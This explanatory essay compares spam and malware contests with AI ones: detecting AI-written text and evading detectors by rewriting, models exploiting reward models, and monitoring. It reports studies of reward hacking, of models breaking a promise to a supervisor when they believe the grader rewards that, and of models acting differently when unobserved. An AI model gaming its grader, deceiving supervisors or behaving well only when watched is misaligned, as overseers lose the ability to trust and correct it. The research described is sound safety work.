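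For text CAPTCHAs, the attacker was the side that had to cover the different types of puzzle, and by 2018 solvers could learn most of those that people could read. This resembles the later stage of the model, with the solver in the defender's position.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the defender's later advantage also depends on the defender spending the money. During the Storm campaign, large providers blocked almost all the pharmacy spam, while many small domains appeared to have no effective protection. Average spending across all defenders would not have shown that difference.

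### What the figures miss

Many of the figures come from companies that make or run detectors. Stein and colleagues all worked at Facebook when they wrote that their system had helped make the site "the safest place on the Internet". They knew details that outsiders did not, but also had a reason to present their work favourably.

Even an honest company can't count the attacks it doesn't notice. AI Village says that finding out about a bypass is remarkably difficult and that experienced teams spend most of their time on this problem. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) lists getting enough correctly labelled accounts among the main challenges in finding abusive users on social networks. If the labels come mostly from attacks that existing systems caught, a new detector can look better than it is.

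Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of a model's decisions by hand. If an email provider checks 3,000 accepted messages and finds no missed spam, it can be fairly confident that less than 0.1% of accepted mail is spam. A provider that accepts a billion messages a day could still be missing up to a million spam messages daily. A rare targeted fraud would probably not appear in the sample, and the person checking might not recognise it if it did.

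Attackers may also switch to another method, which makes a detector look successful even if total harm hardly changes. Facebook's *My first year fighting spam* (2012) describes how the company blocked self-XSS, which tricks users into running an attacker's code in their own browsers. The attackers switched to a malicious browser extension disguised as a video plug-in. The new attack required much more effort from victims, so Facebook had probably made the attackers less productive. If attackers switch to an easier or more profitable method instead, the detector may have achieved little.

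The judgments about who won also date from different periods. The best account of the victory over polymorphic viruses is from 1997, and the best outside measurement of spam filtering is from 2008. Contests that left a long public record may differ from those that companies kept private. There are only seven cases, and several involve the same spammers and email providers, so more than one explanation can fit them equally well.

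## What the record suggests for contests between AI systems

Two contests between AI systems resemble the older ones. In one, people use AI to write essays, reviews or social media posts, and schools, publishers and websites use software to detect such text. In the other, a developer trains a model to get high scores from a reward model, and the training can teach the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

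Detecting AI text is most like filtering spam by its wording. A writer can change almost any word and can often test the result against a detector, because companies sell access to them. A teacher who checks one essay also lacks the other evidence that filters used to stop bulk spam, such as a sender's record or reports from thousands of recipients.

Training against a reward model is more like attacking a malware classifier that anyone can download. The attacker sees the result of every attempt, and the classifier's weaknesses remain until its owner retrains it.

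### The limit on detecting AI text

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proved a limit on how well any detector can do. The limit depends on how much human and AI writing overlap, measured by total variation distance (TV). For any collection of possible texts, such as all essays that use "moreover" at least three times, the chance that an AI text belongs to it may differ from the chance that a human text does. TV is the largest such difference across all possible collections. It is 0 if people and AI produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

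They measure the detector by AUROC, the chance that it scores an AI text higher than a human one (the AUC used earlier for malware classifiers). AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots the share of AI texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged, as the threshold changes. The limit is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The proof follows from the shape of that curve.

1. At any threshold, the texts that the detector flags form a collection. By the definition of TV, the share of AI texts in it can exceed the share of human texts by at most TV. A detector that wrongly flags a share *f* of human texts therefore catches at most *f* + TV of the AI texts.
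2. Guessing produces a diagonal line, because it catches AI texts and flags human ones at the same rate. The area under the diagonal is 1/2. The best possible curve runs TV above the diagonal, which adds an area of TV.
3. No detector can catch more than 100% of AI texts, so the part of the raised line above 100% doesn't count. The area to subtract is a triangle with two sides of length TV, or TV²/2.

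If TV is 0.2, AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68, so even the best possible detector would rank an AI text above a human one at most 68% of the time. A school that kept the false positive rate to 1% to avoid false accusations would catch at most 21% of AI essays. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

The proof does not establish how large TV is for real writing. Sadasivan and colleagues expected it to shrink as models got better at imitating people. They estimated TV for four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and found that the larger versions were closer to human web text. But to make the estimate feasible, they sorted all word fragments into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups, which discards most of the information a detector could use.

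### Many texts from one source

A detector may have more than one text from the same source. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) showed that with enough of these texts, a detector can tell human from AI writing even if the difference between them is small.

Suppose the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human posts is 0.2. A detector that flags 40% of human posts can then flag at most 60% of AI posts. Even at that limit, its result on one post is weak evidence. But if an account has 101 posts and the detector calls it a bot when it flags more than half of them, it would catch about 98% of bots and wrongly flag about 2% of people. With 401 posts, each error rate would fall below 1 in 10,000.

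For *n* independent texts, the distance between the two sources grows roughly as

TV for *n* texts ≈ 1 − e^(−*nI*)

where *I* measures how different the sources are. In Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem, the number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV takes four times as many texts. A survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), agrees that the original limit is too pessimistic because it ignores the number and length of the texts.

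Sadasivan and colleagues replied that real texts are often not independent. Sentences in one document are related, so splitting an essay into 50 sentences doesn't give a detector 50 separate pieces of evidence. A teacher can't easily ask a student for several essays on the same assignment, and a person may edit some of a bot's posts.

The two sides have different uses in mind. A social media company judging accounts is in a similar position to an email provider facing bulk spam, while a teacher judging one essay is closer to a company that receives a single fraudulent email.

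### What tests have found

So far, better models have not made ordinary AI text undetectable. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked general-purpose models to judge who had written each of 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, a specialised commercial detector. Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English, and Pangram flagged none. One co-author works for Pangram's maker.

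Sadasivan and colleagues' limit also implies that a detector can catch 97% of AI texts with almost no false positives only if the total variation distance between human and AI writing is at least about 0.97, so the two hardly overlapped in these tests.

Models got better at judging who wrote a document's wording as their own writing improved. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) was right 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2 (2025) was right 75% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) was right 94% of the time.

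The false positive rates are impressive but uncertain. A detector that makes no errors on 9,687 texts could plausibly still have a true rate as high as 0.03%, or 30 false accusations for every 100,000 honest essays. Carbon also flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had judged human, though AI may have written some of them.

AI text may remain easy to recognise partly because developers train models to be helpful assistants, not to write like a typical person. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after this training. They had each version of Meta's Llama-3-8B continue a human text from its first sentence. On average, the detectors GPTZero and Pangram rated text from the version without assistant training 97% and 99% likely to be human, and text from the assistant version 30% and 17%.

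This suggests that detectors recognise habits that models pick up when they are trained as assistants. The earlier version's text may be closer to human writing, or the detectors may have been trained on little text of that kind. Either way, detection could become much harder if popular models lost those habits.

Rewriting can also make AI text harder to detect, though not reliably. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), heavy rewriting reduced the share that one detector caught from 99.5% to 67.5%, but light rewriting did not lower any detector's AUROC. *ARB* (2026) cites a drop of 12 to 13 percentage points in accuracy after translation, summarising or paraphrasing. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) tested five detectors on rewrites by current models, and only one had an AUROC above 0.8, though some of the others used much older methods.

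*Humanized but Still True?* also warns that rewriting can introduce errors, such as a changed number or a missing name, so a journalist would have to check the rewritten text. The need to keep the text accurate is similar to the malware author's need to keep a program working, but weaker, since an essay with a wrong date can still get a good mark.

Rewriting can also cause detectors to wrongly flag honest writers. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set nine detectors to flag 1% of human texts, then altered the human texts. Paraphrasing raised the false positive rate to 14–20% for three of the detectors.

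Whether a paraphrased text still counts as human depends partly on the definition. Desai and colleagues counted the wording as AI-written if a model had edited it at all, and one of their data sets included edits that typically changed only 2% of the words. Even Claude Fable 5.2 classified only 81% of AI-rewritten or AI-edited texts correctly.

Judging by the share they catch, detectors are ahead on unaltered AI text. Their lead is less secure against a writer who tests each draft with a detector. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol can judge 1,000 documents for $27, so a writer could afford to test hundreds of drafts.

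### Why training against a grader resembles evasion

A reward model starts from human judgments. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Training then adjusts the reward model's scores, *R*, to fit these choices as well as possible according to the formula

chance that people prefer *A* to *B* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*R*(*A*) − *R*(*B*))))

If *A* scores two points more than *B*, the formula predicts that people will prefer *A* 88% of the time. The developer then trains another model to maximise

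average score − *β* × (distance from the original model)

The second term penalizes the model for changing too much. A larger *β* keeps the model closer to responses like those people have already judged.

In effect, the reward model is a detector of bad responses. A false negative is a bad response that gets a high score, and training reinforces it as strongly as a good response with the same score. If the reward model never changes, training amounts to evasion with unlimited feedback.

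A training run also gets better feedback than Lowd and Meek's spammer, who got only a yes or no from each of more than 60,000 tests. A run that produces 500 responses at each of 1,000 steps (invented figures) gets 500,000 scores, and each score shows how close a response came to the best one.

Nobody in this process has to look for the reward model's mistakes or want to exploit them. This makes the process more like the cobra bounty than like spam, because the developer itself rewards the wrong thing.

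### Finding the mistakes first

A developer can search for these mistakes before training does. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, built a system called Adv-RM that trains an attacking model against a target reward model. It uses a second reward model to help identify bad responses. If *R*₁ is the target's score and *R*₂ the second model's, the attacker tries to maximise

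*R*₁ − *λR*₂, as long as *R*₁ is above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt

The number *λ* is usually greater than 1, which rewards the attacker for finding responses that the second model scores very low. A large disagreement between the target and the second model suggests that the response is unlike the training data and that the target has scored it too high.

In tests on three leading reward models, human judges agreed that Adv-RM had fooled the target model in 79% to 100% of cases, compared with at most 24% for two other methods. Some of the overrated responses had no punctuation, and some had gibberish in the middle. The judges examined only 50 responses per method for each target, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

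An AI judge was less reliable than people. For one reward model, people confirmed 83% of the successes and the AI judge only 24%. Part of the difference may come from the AI judge's stricter test, which required it to prefer the same response in both orders. But Bukharin and colleagues also suspected that the bad responses fooled the judge.

They then added about 1,000 of the bad responses to the reward model's training data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as better, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked. Models trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell. The repaired reward model also scored slightly higher on a standard test, 84.0% instead of 83.3%.

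This matches the results of adversarial training for spam filters and malware classifiers, including the limits. The researchers used the same attack to find the mistakes and to test the repair, so a different attack might still succeed. Their method also misses any response that both reward models score too highly. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. The process took 672 hours of computing on a high-end chip, three times as much as ordinary training.

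### Learning what the grader wants

Adv-RM repairs particular mistakes, but training can also teach a model a more general strategy: work out what its grader rewards, then produce it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to observe because a model that pursues reward and one that pursues its developer's intent behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

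To separate the two motives, they trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a task in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but can finish only by breaking the promise.

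The versions of OpenAI's o3 used came from different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version | Believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 percentage points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 percentage points |

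The late version's honesty depended mainly on what it believed about the grader. Coding style showed a similar trend. When the grader disagreed with another authority, such as the user, about how to write a program, later versions followed the grader's preference more often. When two other authorities disagreed, the model's choices changed comparatively little from version to version, so it is unlikely that the model had simply become more obedient.

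The method also identified a model already known to seek rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, describes a model that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. In one test of coding style, this model's bias towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The versions tested had no safety training, so these results don't show how the released o3 behaves. The trend also varied between coding tests, and the invented documents seem to have made the models think more about honesty in general. But the difference between 16 and 78 points is large, and each percentage in the table comes from about 300 trials.

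A better grader might not remove reward-seeking. If a developer penalises a bad action, the model may learn only that this grader marks it down, and then behave well while it expects to be graded. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as companies use more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding high scores. By contrast, malware in the older contests had no general understanding of antivirus products, so its author had to supply that knowledge.

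### The pessimistic reading

Gleave and colleagues (2023) argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that such problems could undermine most plans for making advanced AI safe. Many of these plans use helper systems, such as reward models, to train or check a more powerful main system. The researchers expected the helpers to have exploitable weaknesses, as all other machine learning systems seemed to. When the main system trains on a helper's scores, "exploiting the helper is part of the training objective".

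Their best evidence that greater ability does not remove such weaknesses comes from the board game Go. They had trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays better than any human. The program beat KataGo in 97% of games, although its training used less than 14% as much computing as KataGo's. KataGo's developers had designed it to withstand opponents, so systems designed without that aim may be at least as vulnerable.

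A subjective assessment from March 2023 rated the risk of exploitation as high for training on a reward model and for methods in which AI helps people judge a stronger AI. It rated the risk as low to medium for training a model to imitate human examples and for tools that only check a finished model, because the main system has less incentive or opportunity to fool them. It gave a 20% chance that researchers would make AI systems robust enough to prevent catastrophic exploitation before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would do so afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would.

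Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, gave a similar warning in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. By his count, researchers had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years on small changes that make image classifiers fail, and had made very limited progress. He broke one recent defence, which had appeared at a leading security conference, by changing a single character in its code. This reduced the classifier's accuracy under attack to 5%.

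He thought language models would be harder to defend in one respect, because researchers have no formula for whether an answer is harmful, whereas they can check automatically whether a classifier still calls a cat a cat. A bad defence could therefore go unnoticed for longer. He advised researchers to choose safety problems that do not require solving adversarial examples first.

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares safety training with patching insecure software. Developers block one way of misusing a model, and users soon find another. In the researchers' view, defenders cannot stay ahead while new attacks take far fewer resources than new defences. Their main example is memory errors in languages such as C, which decades of patches failed to eliminate. Programmers avoid most of these errors by switching to a language such as Rust,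 whose design rules them out. Similarly, the researchers want AI systems whose designs provide some guarantee of safety.

The history of spam is a reason to doubt that attackers always win when their attacks take little effort. But defenders contained spam with signals that spammers could not easily change, and a grader given only a model's answer may have no such signal.

The danger may also be smaller than the image research suggests. Attackers in that research could usually examine every part of the classifier, which Carlini acknowledged may have made the problem too hard. A developer does not have to give a model that much access to its grader. Carlini also thought that text might be easier to defend than images because it can be changed in fewer ways, although it would be harder to tell whether a defence worked.

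### Why a grader may not need to be perfect

Other researchers reply that a reward model only has to be accurate about the responses that the current model produces. If training starts to exploit a mistake, the resulting responses will appear among those that people label. People will rate them poorly, and once the developer retrains the reward model, those responses will no longer score well. The penalty for moving too far from the original model gives people time to correct such mistakes.

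Suppose people label 2,000 responses a day, and one response in 10,000 exploits a mistake in the reward model. On most days, nobody will see an example. But because these responses earn high scores, training makes them more common. Once they make up one response in 100, people will see about 20 a day. Exploiting a reward model thus tends to expose its weaknesses, as long as people can recognise the bad responses.

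The developer can also return to a version of the model from before it learned the exploit and continue training with the corrected reward model. This costs more but avoids building on behaviour the developer never meant to reward. A mail provider has no equivalent option, because it cannot erase what spammers have learned.

Gleave and colleagues accept that fresh human labels help, but worry that a model may find the reward model's mistakes faster than people can correct them, or learn to fool the people as well. The disagreement depends partly on how far each correction generalises. Labelling can keep up if 20 labels lead the reward model to give low scores to a whole class of bad responses. But if each label fixes only responses almost identical to the one labelled, the developer might as well have people score everything.

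Adv-RM is modest evidence for the hopeful view, since about 1,000 examples were enough to stop an attack that had succeeded most of the time. But the attacking model was fairly small, with 8 billion parameters, so the result can't show what would happen with a more capable attacker.

People also disagree about how much harm a fooled reward model would do. If it rewards gibberish, the result is a bad product, which the developer has a commercial reason to fix. Rewarding misbehaviour that looks like good work is more dangerous, because later training may make the misbehaviour harder to notice instead of removing it.

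### What is different this time

The table lists the main differences between the older contests and a contest between a model in training and its grader.

| Difference | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer owns both sides | Developer | It can pause or undo the model's training |
| The developer controls the feedback | Developer | It can keep some graders out of training |
| The developer can inspect the model's internals | Developer | They may reveal what the answers do not |
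| The model may be more capable than its grader | Model | The grader may not understand what is wrong |
| The model makes far more attempts | Model | Training can find even rare mistakes |
| The model need not intend to deceive | Mostly the model | Raising the cost of an attack will not deter it |
| One miss may do far more harm than one spam message | Model | A high catch rate may not be enough |

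Control over feedback is probably the developer's most useful advantage, given how much evaders in the older contests gained from testing. A developer can train a model on one grader's scores and use a separate grader only to check the result. But Gleave and colleagues point out that a developer who keeps changing the training until the model passes the separate grader is in effect selecting models that pass that grader.

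Inspecting a model's internals has no close equivalent in the spam contest, because email providers could never observe what spammers were thinking. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that Anthropic used to read the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8. It detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes sampled. Nobody knows how many cases the monitor missed, so the result is more useful as a warning sign than as a measurement of how common such awareness is.

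A capable model is a problem mainly when its grader is less capable. The best text detectors in Desai and colleagues' tests included some of the most capable models available, which suggests that graders can improve along with the models they grade. But recognising who wrote a text is easier than finding a subtle error in a long proof or program. A developer who uses a small grader to save money also gives up some of that improvement.

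The lack of intent has mixed effects. Spammers gave up on attacks that did not pay, whereas training will reinforce any behavior that exploits a mistake to raise the score, however little anyone gains from it. But a model with no plan to deceive will not save an exploit for later or deliberately avoid a known test. A reward-seeking model is more worrying here because it may behave differently when it infers that nobody is grading it. Williams-King and colleagues compare this with malware that does nothing suspicious inside a simulated computer.

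Repeated attempts are most dangerous when a single miss can do serious harm. Suppose a monitor independently catches 99% of a model's harmful actions. If the model attempts 100, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. An email provider can't prevent a spammer from trying again, but a developer can shut a model down at the first alarm. The chance that any harmful action gets through then falls to 1%, because the model can try again only if its first attempt was missed.

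To get this benefit, the developer has to act on every alarm. But if harmful actions are rare, most alarms may be false, as with intrusion detectors, and a developer who shut the model down each time could hardly use it. A second, more careful check could remove most of the false alarms, provided it does not also remove the real ones.
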